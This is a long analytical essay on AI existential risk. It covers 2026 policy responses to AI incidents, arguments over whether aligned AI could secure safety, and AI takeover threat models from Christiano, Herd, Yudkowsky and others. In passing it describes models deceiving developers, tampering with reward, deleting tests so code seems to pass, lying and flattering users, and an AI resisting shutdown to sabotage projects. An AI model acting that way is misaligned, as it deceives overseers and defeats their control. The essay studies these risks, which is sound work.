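The White House mainly asked for voluntary promises. On 29 September, Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the term his administration now prefers for AI). Under the accord, as summarised in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company will monitor its models, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. Outside auditors will examine both, and a committee of the company's board will make sure problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as the law firm Baker Botts points out in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

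The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now leads a task force that is considering whether the law should require companies to report incidents. He says that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. The task force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to give Trump its recommendations. Two Democrats in Congress had criticised it by mid-October, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it was a public-relations exercise.

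Trump himself still refuses to slow AI down. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes his November speech to a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He conceded that people had to be careful with AI, but called it "almost completely good" and said the United States would not allow anyone to control or stifle it.

Members of Congress proposed much tougher rules. In September, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) explains that the House version would also stop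 anyone from training a model with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new federal department had written safety rules. That threshold is only ten times the limit in the MIRI team's draft treaty. Both bills were still in committee in November.

Anthropic has shown members of Congress a bill of its own. The bill would let the government block a model only if the Department of Commerce persuaded a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer.

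Voters reacted too. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and 56% of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), which cites the poll, adds that voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. This resembles the public reaction to nuclear accidents, but we can't tell how much of it is about dangerous AI, because many people object to data centres for using a lot of electricity and water. Restricting data centres might slow AI development a little without making any system safer.

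The new Congress will find it hard to turn this mood into law. Trump can veto its bills, and the Democrats' majorities, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new cross-party caucus of more than two dozen House members that plans to respond quickly to AI failures and help write laws. It also reports that when House Democrats considered setting up a special committee on AI, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction, which is the kind of obstacle Yudkowsky's book describes.

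Congress may act sooner on chip exports to China. House leaders from both parties support tighter limits, but much of the recent momentum came from a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and had little to do with escaping agents.

States had started earlier. In spring 2026, New York finalised its RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of the most advanced models and takes effect in January 2027. The act predates the Hugging Face incident, so it wasn't a response to that warning. Lau and colleagues think states may now move faster than Congress because Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November.

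The American and Chinese governments also began to talk about AI. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

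None of these agreements limits what either country may build, so they fall far short of the deal in Kokotajlo's Plan A. They do give officials some practice at discussing AI accidents with a rival, and any such deal would require those discussions.

### What each side can claim

Soares was wrong to say that a warning shot probably wouldn't make a dent in AI research. Failures much smaller than the ones he was discussing led two of the leading companies to stop some of their work, and OpenAI also held back a model it had planned to release. The prediction market's 7% now looks far too low. The reader who thought a warning shot might change companies' behaviour without changing policy much came closest to describing 2026.

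Soares's broader pessimism has proved more accurate. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models after 11 days. The president asked the companies to police themselves, and Congress had passed none of the proposed safety bills by the end of November. Soares had also put more hope in companies than in governments, and the companies did act first.

Carlsmith can point to how strongly people reacted to incidents that killed nobody. But he predicted research bans and threats of force only after a disaster on the scale of a world war, and no such disaster happened in 2026, so that prediction was not tested. It is also too early to judge the slower effects. The backlash against nuclear power took years to change what countries built, and the new Congress does not meet until January 2027.

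The responses were also very uneven, which is some evidence against the idea that one level of competence determines every condition. Within a few months, two companies held back their own work, a president refused to slow the industry down, and two rival governments agreed to warn each other about accidents. The conditions are therefore probably less closely linked than Soares suggests. This weakens the case for optimism, because all the conditions are much more likely to hold together if they share a strong common factor. If the link is weak, companies can behave well while governments fail, or the reverse, which makes a long list of separate requirements more worrying.

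## Could aligned AI systems bring about the remaining conditions?

Even if human competence links the conditions only weakly, aligned AI might link them more strongly. If developers build AI systems that match the best human experts and do what people ask, people could use them to work on the remaining conditions. The systems could find ways to align their more powerful successors, fix software vulnerabilities, advise governments, and help countries monitor compliance with treaties. On this view, people have to achieve alignment mostly by themselves, but achieving it makes the other successes much more likely.

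The claim is about the last term in this version of the chain rule:

P(all five conditions) = P(alignment) × P(the other four, given alignment)

Suppose alignment and the four other conditions are independent, and each has a 60% chance of holding. The other four then have about a 13% chance of all holding, and all five have about an 8% chance. If help from aligned AI raises the chance of each of the other four to 90%, the chance that all four hold given alignment is about 66%, and the chance that all five hold rises to about 39%. The chance of meeting all five can't rise above 60%, the chance of alignment.

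Solving alignment would be evidence that people were handling AI competently, which would make the other conditions more likely to be met even without the AI systems' help. But the systems could help meet those conditions even if people had solved alignment only by luck.

Aligned AI systems could not help with conditions that must be met before they exist. They can't give their developers the time needed to align them, and they may be no use against a misaligned system that a reckless company has already released. Some of the required governance and restraint therefore has to come from people alone.

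### What solving alignment would provide

In the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith defines the alignment problem in terms of two goals, safety and benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power against their users' and designers' intentions and end up dominating the planet. Benefits means having access to most of the good that superintelligent AI could do. People solve the alignment problem if they achieve both goals while building superintelligent agents and learning to get useful work out of them safely. If they never build such agents, they have only avoided the problem.

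This definition requires only access to the benefits of superintelligence, so a totalitarian regime that used it mainly for bad ends could still have solved alignment. Solving alignment in this sense also doesn't guarantee safety, even for the next few decades. One company might solve the problem after another company's AI had already escaped human control, or might have too little power to affect what its rivals did. Carlsmith says that solving alignment in his sense is far from enough on its own. The other conditions would still have to be met, and the optimistic argument is that AI would help to meet them.

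He cares most about help with the arrival of advanced AI itself, including governance, coordination and the safety of the next generation of systems. If superintelligent advisers could find no safe way to build anything more powerful, they could at least say so, and people working alone would not have found one either.

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), a later essay in the series, Carlsmith argues that AI systems could start providing this help well before superintelligence, and he describes several kinds of work they could do.

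- **Alignment research.** AI systems already label parts of neural networks, grade other models' answers and look for signs of cheating in their reasoning. Later ones could propose ideas, run the experiments and interpret the results.
- **Defences.** They could prove mathematically that important software is secure, watch for rogue AI systems, detect attempts to manipulate people, and speed up the development of vaccines and cheap tests for new diseases.
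- **Advice.** They could forecast what would happen if a company trained or released a given model. Forecasting suits AI because events show which predictions were right, so developers can use the results for training.
- **Agreements.** They could suggest deals that leave every side better off, design ways to make promises verifiable, and carry out inspections that reveal cheating without revealing other secrets.

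Ordinary AI systems might help just by doing business, because that would leave a rogue system fewer easy ways to make money. Carlsmith expects many small improvements by many people and systems to add up, so his plan does not depend on a pivotal act, a single piece of work that saves the world.

However, AI systems can also help build more capable ones. Carlsmith describes this as one of two feedback loops. In the other, safe AI systems improve alignment methods, forecasts and agreements, which lets people safely use the next, more capable generation. The second loop has to stay ahead of the first or slow it down. Carlsmith thinks that if only the first loop gets large amounts of AI labour, disaster is likely unless alignment is fairly easy or people hold AI development back a great deal.

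### Copying a rival's strategy

A rival might still release a misaligned AI after careful developers had solved alignment. Soares argued that the careful group must therefore stop everyone else. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, described a less demanding possibility, in which a group of people with similar resources can match any strategy a misaligned AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, and gain about as much influence themselves. Their influence must be flexible, meaning useful for many purposes, because people haven't yet decided what they want the future to be like.

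The name comes from the mathematics of games. In two-player games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win. If she had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use her strategy himself.

Suppose people with aligned AI control 99% of the world's resources and a misaligned AI controls 1%. The people could split into 99 groups, each as strong as the misaligned AI, and each group could copy whatever that AI did. Together, the groups should expect to keep about 99% of the influence. They might do better by joining forces to shut the misaligned AI down. If this argument is right, humanity could tolerate a few reckless developers.

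The assumption could fail in several ways, most obviously if alignment remains unsolved or if aligned systems are much less capable than misaligned ones. A misaligned rival would then have a cognitive advantage that people couldn't match.

A misaligned AI may also be more patient than humans. People who want to enjoy their wealth now will invest less of it than a system that cares only about the distant future, so their share of total wealth will gradually shrink. Christiano thought this might give misaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic picture. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI risk, replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value.

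People's physical fragility is another problem, because a machine that doesn't need to breathe can threaten to poison the air, and people can't usefully make the same threat in return.

People might also hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, a worry Christiano raised in his replies to Dai. Some might never try to align their systems, even if they knew how. He said this probably belonged among the failures in his post.

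Dai mainly objected that an AI system that defers to its users will defer to their mistaken decisions too. If a user can't understand a subtle strategy, she may refuse to let her AI copy it, while a misaligned rival needs no one's permission. Dai concluded that there is a basic tension between letting people correct an AI system and having it compete successfully.

Christiano answered that he had a broader kind of instruction in mind. The user would tell the AI to gain flexible influence and make sure she stayed in control of it, rather than to start a car company. The system would learn from a still more capable AI which resources were worth having, and would act on what she would want after thinking it over. This deals with much of the objection, but it makes alignment much harder, because the system must predict its user's considered wishes in situations she can't follow instead of carrying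 out orders she understands.

Dai also suggested treating the assumption as a goal, since people would have to work to make it true. Even if they succeeded, copying would only preserve existing shares of power. A dictator who began with half the world's resources could expect to keep half, and people without any AI would be unable to copy.

### Herd's case that people with aligned AI could still destroy each other

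Copying a rival's strategy doesn't help if the rival wins with its first move. Seth Herd argued in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that aligned AI could make such a move possible. Herd works on alignment and thinks people can probably solve it, at least in the sense of building AI that follows its owner's instructions, but he was no longer sure he wanted to help without first understanding what would happen next.

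His argument goes as follows.

1. The first AGIs will probably follow orders. The people in charge like power, and it looks easier to make a system follow instructions than to give it good values of its own.
2. If AI improves fairly gradually, the first AGI won't be able to stop all other projects cleanly. Its owners would have to sabotage rivals' computers and then monitor everyone, which might fail or start a nuclear war. They may not dare to try.
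3. More and more people will therefore control AGIs, and these will eventually be able to improve themselves without human help.
4. Any owner could order an AGI to hide, build factories that build more factories, make itself cleverer, and attack when it was ready. Whoever did this first would probably win.

Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do worse if everyone does so. People usually avoid the worst outcome by dealing with each other repeatedly and punishing cheats, but here the first betrayal might end the game, leaving no chance to punish it. He thinks the least scrupulous owner is the most likely to betray the others first, because a decent person would hesitate to risk mass destruction.

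The danger grows with the number of owners. If each had a 1% chance per year of ordering an attack, independently of the others, nine owners would produce about a 9% chance of at least one attack each year. With 300 owners, the chance would be about 95%. Herd notes that the world has survived nuclear weapons so far, but that only nine countries have them.

After a long discussion with readers, he concluded that none of their suggestions solved the problem. He thought humanity could survive for a while with a handful of superintelligent systems controlled by a few governments, but not indefinitely unless the systems invented new ways to cooperate. He hoped the danger would become obvious to the first people who talked to a superhuman AGI. They might then ban further AGI development, enforce the ban with their own AGI, and share the benefits widely enough for other countries to accept it. Finally,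 they would use their obedient system to work out how to build one with good values, and let that one act independently.

This hopeful story also requires several things to go right. The first owners must see the danger, stop every rival without starting a war, keep their promises to the rest of the world, and prevent anyone among them from seizing power. They must then solve a harder version of alignment. In the discussion, Herd put humanity's overall odds at roughly 50–50. Since he expected the first serious attempt at alignment to succeed, much of his remaining doubt must concern what happens afterwards.

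### Replies to Herd

One reader thought Herd's argument contradicted itself. If the first attack wins, a well-meaning group could use the same abilities to stop everyone else from building AGI. If those abilities aren't enough to stop everyone, the attacker can't win permanently either. Herd accepted that the same abilities would serve both purposes, but he worried that the well-meaning group would delay because success might be bloody, and that the worst group wouldn't. He later added that the first owners of AGI would probably try to stop the others before it spread widely, even at some risk.

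Another reader pointed out that everyone involved would have superhuman advice. If an attack was likely to end in disaster and a cooperative plan offered most people something better, their AI systems would tell them so. The reader acknowledged that this doesn't prove such a plan exists, and Herd wasn't sure that one does. Good advice would prevent wars that start from miscalculation, but it might encourage an owner who really could win to attack.

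A third reply was that growth helps defenders too. An attacker who told an AGI to build factories in secret would face many other AGIs that had far more resources and could be growing just as fast. Herd answered that responsible owners would hold back from turning the Moon into a weapons factory. He also thinks physics favours attackers, because it is easier to release a lot of energy than to build something that can withstand it. But he admitted that the balance between attack and defence is unknown.

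In a related reply, a reader argued that most AGI owners want to survive, so every new owner adds a member to the coalition against any attacker. Herd replied that nuclear deterrence works because an attacker expects to die as well, whereas someone with a hidden AGI might expect to live. He did think the reader's idea of restoring the fear of dying might be a workable strategy. The coalition would also have to find the attacker in time, and Herd thought that would take surveillance almost everywhere.

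This dispute depends more on whether attack beats defence than on anything about alignment. If defenders can reliably detect and outgrow an attacker, Christiano's 99% can keep their share and Herd's scenario fails at its fourth step. If they can't, then even with alignment solved, a lasting peace is possible only while very few people control AGI. One participant called the balance between attack and defence a giant crux and was astonished that they knew of no literature on it.

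### When the help might arrive

AI systems might become useful for safety only when it is too late. Carlsmith hopes for what he calls a sweet spot, a period when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety greatly but still unable to overpower humanity. He writes that people might not benefit from one if systems become dangerous before they become useful enough, if progress is so fast that the period lasts only weeks, or if people can't get good safety work out of systems capable of doing it.

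*Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives a partial answer to the first worry. An AI system able to take over the world would probably also be able to do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and it would eventually need to in order to align its own successors. So for at least some time before a loss of control, somebody would probably have systems with this ability, though they would still have to get those systems to use it honestly.

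The time available could nevertheless be very short. Suppose alignment would take human researchers 20 years, and developers have six months between the first AI able to do the research and the first one able to overpower them. AI would then have to make alignment research 40 times faster. AI may also speed up capabilities research before it speeds up alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that leading models already help develop their successors, and asks whether they can do as much for alignment.

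Carlsmith admits that he has no clever solution to a shortage of time, money or staff. Developers would have to invest in safety work and slow down when necessary. If they can slow down for only a limited period, doing it during the sweet spot would allow more research than doing it earlier. But he concedes that people have good reason to distrust a company that keeps racing and promises to slow down at the last moment. Practising restraint earlier might also make it easier later. Either way, the argument relies on developers restraining themselves, which is one of the conditions AI was supposed to help bring about.

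### Who the help would serve

An obedient AI helps whoever controls it. Who controls it matters little for goals that almost everyone shares. A dictator, a company and a democracy all want to avoid being killed by a rogue AI or an engineered disease, so each would have reason to use aligned AI against those dangers. But they don't all want to prevent tyranny, and the dictator may use the same AI to make tyranny permanent.

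Governance falls in between. Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* describes three causes of institutional failure. AI could help most with two of them, by giving decision-makers information they can trust and by helping groups get out of arrangements that no member can leave individually. It could do much less about the third, decision-makers who gain from deciding badly. A lack of proposals was not what held Congress back in 2026, since it had several AI safety bills to choose from.

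The earlier calculation changes if the help is this uneven. Suppose aligned AI raises two of the other four conditions to 90% and leaves the other two at 60%. The chance that all four hold is then 29%, and the chance that all five hold is about 17%. That is about twice the figure for independent conditions, but less than half the optimistic figure.

Some of Herd's readers wanted to solve this by giving AI systems a conscience, so that they would refuse to help with atrocities. Anyone with a copy of an openly available model could remove its conscience, so one reader thought the conscience could survive only if developers kept the model on their own computers and let people use it over the internet. This would stop criminals from removing the conscience, but the developers could still change it.

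Successful alignment could also create risks. A reader who opposed giving superintelligence its own values argued that people couldn't undo a mistake in those values. They also imagined a well-meaning AI that sabotages dangerous projects before the public believes in the danger. People would try to shut it down, and it would have to choose between fighting them and letting the projects continue. Herd thinks developers should start with AI that follows instructions, because they can still correct it, and move to AI with good values later. That order keeps mistakes reversible, but for a time the outcome depends on who gives the instructions.

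### Whether people could trust it

Connor Leahy and colleagues made the most basic objection in 2024, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes. They say that the plan to use AI to solve alignment contains an "ordering error", because people need aligned AI before they can safely rely on its help. They say the plan assumes that alignment gets solved at some point, without anyone explaining how. MIRI's leaders held a similar view in early 2024. They thought humanity should first find ways to make people smarter, for instance by copying human brains into software, and leave alignment to those people.

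Carlsmith replies that the first AI systems used as researchers don't have to be superintelligent. They only have to match the best human experts, and aligning a system like that should be easier than aligning a superintelligence. Anyone who could align a superintelligence directly could also align an expert-level system first, then get much faster help with the rest. He now thinks it was a mistake to judge the difficulty of alignment by how hard it would be for people working without AI help.

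This reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because people still have to check research by systems they don't fully trust. Carlsmith distinguishes between checking the work and checking whatever produced it. Scientists do both with human colleagues, because they usually have good reason to believe that a colleague is trying to get the right answer. But an AI system might have learned to write papers that merely look convincing. A power-seeking system might do good work on everything except the research that would constrain it.

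How serious this is depends on the kind of research. People can test an AI's proposed training method by experiment, and they can check its mathematical proofs. Carlsmith is most hopeful about work of this kind. He is more worried about conceptual questions, such as whether an experiment on today's models is evidence about superintelligence, because people check the answers mainly by thinking about them, and human experts already disagree. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to develop better ways of checking the rest.

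That plan is reasonable if the dangerous problems show up in experiments. It would work badly if Yudkowsky is right that the worst ones appear only in systems too capable to test safely, because even a large amount of reliable research would then be about systems that don't have those problems.

One of Herd's readers compared human checkers to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins. The comparison fits superintelligence better than the systems Carlsmith wants to start with, although even a million researchers of ordinary ability would produce more than people could read. Herd answered that agents built from language models already tend to follow instructions, so the first powerful ones probably will too. The same reader then cited several papers on ways to trick supposedly safe models. Herd said he had meant only that a model does what its rightful owner wants, and that he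 needed to think more about users who trick it.

Large research projects would probably use many AI agents together. Anthropic found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. One agent's good behavior may therefore be a poor guide to how a thousand would behave when working together.

### Evidence from automated research in 2026

AI systems can already do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users' attempts to bypass safeguards. The agents repeatedly proposed and tested training methods and data. They had to improve the models' scores on several safety tests without much reducing the models' general abilities.

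Anthropic reports that its own model, Claude, did the research and found a fix for all ten problems. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the safety gap that the study measured, while human researchers closed 20%. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not used to develop them, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had worked on. An agent that had only learned to beat particular tests would probably have failed these checks.

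Earlier in the year, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents study how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). This is a small-scale version of the problem people will face when they supervise AI smarter than themselves. The agents again did better than human researchers.

Both results support the first step of the optimistic argument and are stronger evidence than speculation about future systems. But Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because public tests already measured them. The agents could see whether each attempt had raised the score, which makes this the easiest kind of research to automate. They would have no such guide when working on a problem that nobody knows how to measure. Fixing models 4.7 times larger is also a modest step compared with aligning a system that could overpower its makers.

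These successes fit Carlsmith's expectation that AI will be most useful where an experiment can settle whether an idea works. They are weaker evidence that AI can help with the conceptual questions that worry him more, because people may be unable to recognise a bad answer to those questions.

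## Which of the listed conditions are really necessary?

A condition is necessary only if there is no plausible good outcome without it. Many helpful conditions don't meet this test. Seat belts greatly improve a driver's odds in a crash, but plenty of people survive crashes without one, so anyone who treated seat belts as a requirement would underestimate how many people survive. A list of requirements for surviving AI likewise overstates the danger if humanity has a fair chance of surviving without meeting some of them.

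Soares invented an argument that humanity will survive until 2070 only if it has 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and competent researchers take alignment seriously. Carlsmith replies in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the conclusion depends mainly on how likely it is that humanity needs all three, and that this clearly isn't certain. People might survive even if AGI arrives within 20 years, and a fairly incompetent research community might still solve an easy version of the problem.

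He also wasn't sure what "the probability that we need all three" would mean. He already gives some chance of survival without them, so "need" can't mean that survival would otherwise be impossible. One could instead estimate the chance of survival separately for futures in which no condition fails, one fails, or more than one fails.

Soares's example gives the three conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. If the conditions are independent, there is a 22.5% chance that all three hold, a 45% chance that exactly one fails, and a 32.5% chance that two or more fail. The survival rates below are invented for illustration.

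| Conditions that fail | Chance of this happening | Survival rate if it does | Added to overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 100% | 22.5 points |
| Exactly one | 45% | 30% | 13.5 points |
| Two or three | 32.5% | 5% | 1.6 points |

The overall probability of survival rises from 22.5% to about 38%. Nearly all of the increase comes from futures with a single failure, because they are so common. Survival would become more likely than not if humanity survived about 58% of those futures.

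The calculation also assumes that meeting all three conditions guarantees survival, but conditions can be necessary without being sufficient. If humanity survived in only 90% of the futures that meet all three, the total chance of survival would be about 35%. So someone who relaxes a list because its items aren't strictly necessary should also check whether they are sufficient.

### How far one success can replace another

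The table treats every failure alike, but a shortage of time matters much less if alignment is easy. In 2022 Alex Lintz, who had discussed the problem with Soares, proposed a model with three "pillars" in which one success can partly substitute for another.

| Pillar | Partial success | Strong success |
|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment | Researchers solve alignment months or years after someone could first deploy AGI, and can tell that the solution works | Someone solves it before anyone can deploy AGI, and every developer can use the solution |
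| Deployment decisions | Everyone able to deploy AGI is fairly good at telling real solutions from false ones | They can always tell, and they never deploy an unsafe system |
| Coordination | Laboratories cooperate, or one has a strong lead, so nobody is under great pressure to deploy early | Nearly all countries agree on the danger and control access to computing power |

Humanity needs 100 points in total. It could get about 33 from each pillar, or 90 from one and five from each of the others. Success on one pillar can also make another easier. A reliable way to read an AI system's thoughts might earn 60 points for technical alignment. Telling developers how to use it might then earn another 60 for deployment decisions, since they could see for themselves whether a system was safe.

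Lintz illustrates the model with short stories. In one, Google DeepMind has almost finished aligning its AGI when it hears a false report that Microsoft is about to deploy one. DeepMind deploys its own first, and everyone dies. In another, researchers make little progress on alignment, and the United States and China reach no agreement, but both governments understand the danger and neither releases its AGI. The stalemate lasts 50 years, until people learn to copy human minds into computers and the copies solve alignment.

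To see how much substitution can matter, suppose each of the three pillars independently has an even chance of earning 50 points and otherwise earns 20. If humanity needed 50 from every pillar, its chance of success would be 12.5%. If it needed only 100 in total, two good results and one poor one would be enough, and the chance would rise to 50%.

Even so, Lintz assumes that deploying an unaligned AGI would almost certainly kill everyone, and he considers strong success on any one pillar unlikely. He also isn't sure that a notion like "50% success" means anything. Points are a reasonable way to describe money or research effort, but they describe alignment less well if one overlooked flaw makes it fail completely.

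In a separate online discussion, a reader argued that either a technical solution or competent global governance would mostly suffice. The reader thought governments able to coordinate that well could prevent anyone from building AGI, and would mostly trust researchers with a complete technical solution to use it for everyone's benefit. Others replied that this meant trusting whoever was in charge to turn down almost unlimited power, and that the physicists who built nuclear weapons had little say over their use. Another participant expected people to achieve only poor versions of both, and therefore thought a complete failure of either would be fatal.

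The either-or claim is more plausible for perfect successes than for the partial ones people are likely to get. Even a perfect success at one requires some of the other. Lintz notes that even a cheap and simple alignment method does no good unless developers adopt it. A worldwide ban could remove the need for alignment only if it lasted forever, which would also mean giving up whatever good superintelligence might do.

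### A pivotal act

Many of Soares's conditions are only steps towards a pivotal act, and Christiano (2022) calls that idea misguided in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism, since he thinks AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and COVID lowered his confidence that people would respond well to the risk. But he expects aligned systems to reduce the danger in several ways, none of which has to be decisive. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and take up opportunities that a rogue system would otherwise use to grow explosively.

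Christiano also objects to a pivotal act on political grounds. A company powerful enough to restrict computers everywhere could also dictate a new world order, so governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond. Christiano agrees that persuading governments to adopt the restrictions themselves would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives survival.

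*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) gives the personal views of eight team members, not the company's position, on each item in Yudkowsky's list. The need for a pivotal act was one of the four claims they disagreed with most. They agreed that the period of acute risk has to end, but not that a few people must end it with a single dramatic move. One member thought AGI would be better used to explain the risks of misalignment or design better regulation, and expected most of the world to support a ban on the most dangerous systems as long as people could still build more limited ones.

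Some members of the team thought narrow AI might help people cooperate well enough to end the danger, while others agreed with Yudkowsky that any system strong enough to stop all other AGI projects would itself be dangerous.

A defender of pivotal acts replied that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads to a good future without major deliberate action. The defender complained that critics were relying on general rules, such as that heroism never makes a big difference, and that no one can use such rules to determine whether AI is an exception. This is a good answer to anyone who expects the problem to solve itself, but a weaker one to Christiano and the DeepMind team, who also want deliberate action but expect many people to share in it.

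Even if these criticisms are right, the acute danger must still end, which is close to the stable aftermath on most lists. If one group doesn't have to end it alone, that group doesn't need a secret plan, years of lead time or perfect protection against leaks. But governments and rival companies then have to do more, so anyone who removes the pivotal act from Soares's list should probably lower the odds for coordination. MIRI's current plan for an international halt likewise relies on coordination instead of a pivotal act.

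### Success on the first critical try

Yudkowsky says developers must get alignment right the first time they run a system able to kill everyone. Christiano agrees, but says Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that people can't learn anything useful from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano thinks they can learn a great deal by building small models of alignment failures and by trying to understand a network's workings well enough to meet standards that nobody can yet meet.

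Most of the DeepMind comments on this item also accept the claim with reservations. One points out that if "dangerous" just means that failure leads to extinction, the claim is true by definition. Another says that getting alignment right on the first try may largely mean holding back a system's capabilities until people have solved the problem.

The condition is therefore hard to deny, but how hard it is to meet depends on the size of the last step. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects people to make the first critical try with alignment methods that resemble the sigmoids once used in neural networks. Sigmoids are fairly complicated functions that most networks used for decades, although they made deep networks hard to train. Researchers later found that a far simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, works much better. Yudkowsky expects that nobody will have had time to find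 the simple alignment methods that work before the first critical try.

Christiano answers that developers can keep training for good behaviour as a system's intelligence gradually increases, so nobody has to make one huge leap from weak systems to strong ones. Carlsmith similarly thinks it is misleading to imagine people pressing a big red button with no idea what will happen. He expects developers to release systems in limited settings, learn from what goes wrong, and take away a system's responsibilities when they see problems.

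If these arguments are right, the technical condition is easier to meet, but a good outcome depends more on governance. Christiano says that companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI without solving alignment, so experience won't force them to solve it before it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but doesn't greatly affect the scientific one. Developers could have all the evidence they need and still go ahead without using it.

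A post discussed in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that alignment methods only have to keep working from one model to the next, such as from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and not all the way from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4. The post adds that the sudden gain in capabilities that Yudkowsky predicted had not happened by spring 2026, although developers were already using AI heavily in their research.

A commenter replied that people still had to direct that research, so a sudden gain shouldn't be expected yet. The commenter also thought developers were handling the small steps less well than the post suggested, because OpenAI's o3 model had often lied and newer models had swung between flattering users and arguing with them. The commenter compared an AI system to a clever thief to explain why safeguards might work for years and then fail. Walls and traps may keep the thief out for a while, but developers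 are also making the thief more intelligent.

Even Christiano may have become less confident of gradual progress. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which something, usually the world economy's output, doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Another commenter in the same discussion gave a second-hand report of a recent conversation in which Christiano put the chance of this at only 40%. A fast takeoff by this definition could still leave several years of useful experiments, so it would not prove Yudkowsky right.

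Steady progress so far doesn't rule out a large last step either. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes gradual, predictable improvement followed by a jump to superintelligence. The commenter thought the hard part would be stopping at a system that could do research by itself but was not yet much more competent than people. Stopping there would give developers their best chance to practise before the critical try, but if they can't stop, they may go through that stage too quickly to learn much.

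The date of the critical try isn't fixed either. One of Lintz's readers pointed out that earlier AI systems could make takeover harder, for example by improving security, so that a system would have to be more capable before its failure was fatal. This would give people more time to prepare, but they would still need to succeed eventually.

### Foresight of every lethal problem

Soares says a good outcome requires alignment researchers to see every lethal problem in time to solve it. But Yudkowsky expects some of these problems to appear only in very capable systems, which might, for example, look aligned in order to deceive their developers.

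Christiano replies that people can study this kind of deception in advance. He accepts that a deceptive system could hide other problems, but thinks this hardly changes the overall odds, because if people fail to solve deception they die whether or not there were other problems, and if they solve it they can study the others. By this reasoning, people may be able to deal with some problems one after another instead of foreseeing them all at the start. It doesn't help with a problem that is both invisible beforehand and immediately fatal.

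Several of the DeepMind researchers also thought people could deliberately look for early examples. Weaker models can already learn to tamper with their own reward, or pursue the wrong goal in a new situation, and researchers can study these failures safely. But one researcher expected some differences in degree to become differences in kind, so a harmless example might not resemble the dangerous version closely enough.

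Evidence from current models gives some support to both sides. One participant in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argued that Anthropic's methods for checking its models still depend on the models being unable to hide misalignment, and that this inability is becoming less certain. Another noted that newer models are less likely than earlier ones to delete a program's tests to make it seem to pass. Developers noticed this form of cheating early and reduced it, but the problems people have caught and corrected don't show how many they have missed.

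Yudkowsky also thinks that a world likely to survive would have a plan by now. Christiano doubts that surviving worlds have the kind of plan Yudkowsky wants, and the DeepMind team also rejected this requirement. *Success without dignity* (2023), by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, gives the fullest account of how people might manage without such a plan. Karnofsky estimates that humanity has more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stops growing and produces no surprising insights.

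He writes that most successful human ventures, including the eradication of smallpox, look like "dumpster fires" from up close. A mosquito net with gaping holes can still protect someone from malaria. He expects AI safety to be similar, with standards that companies can get round, imperfect security, and some reckless people even at the best laboratories.

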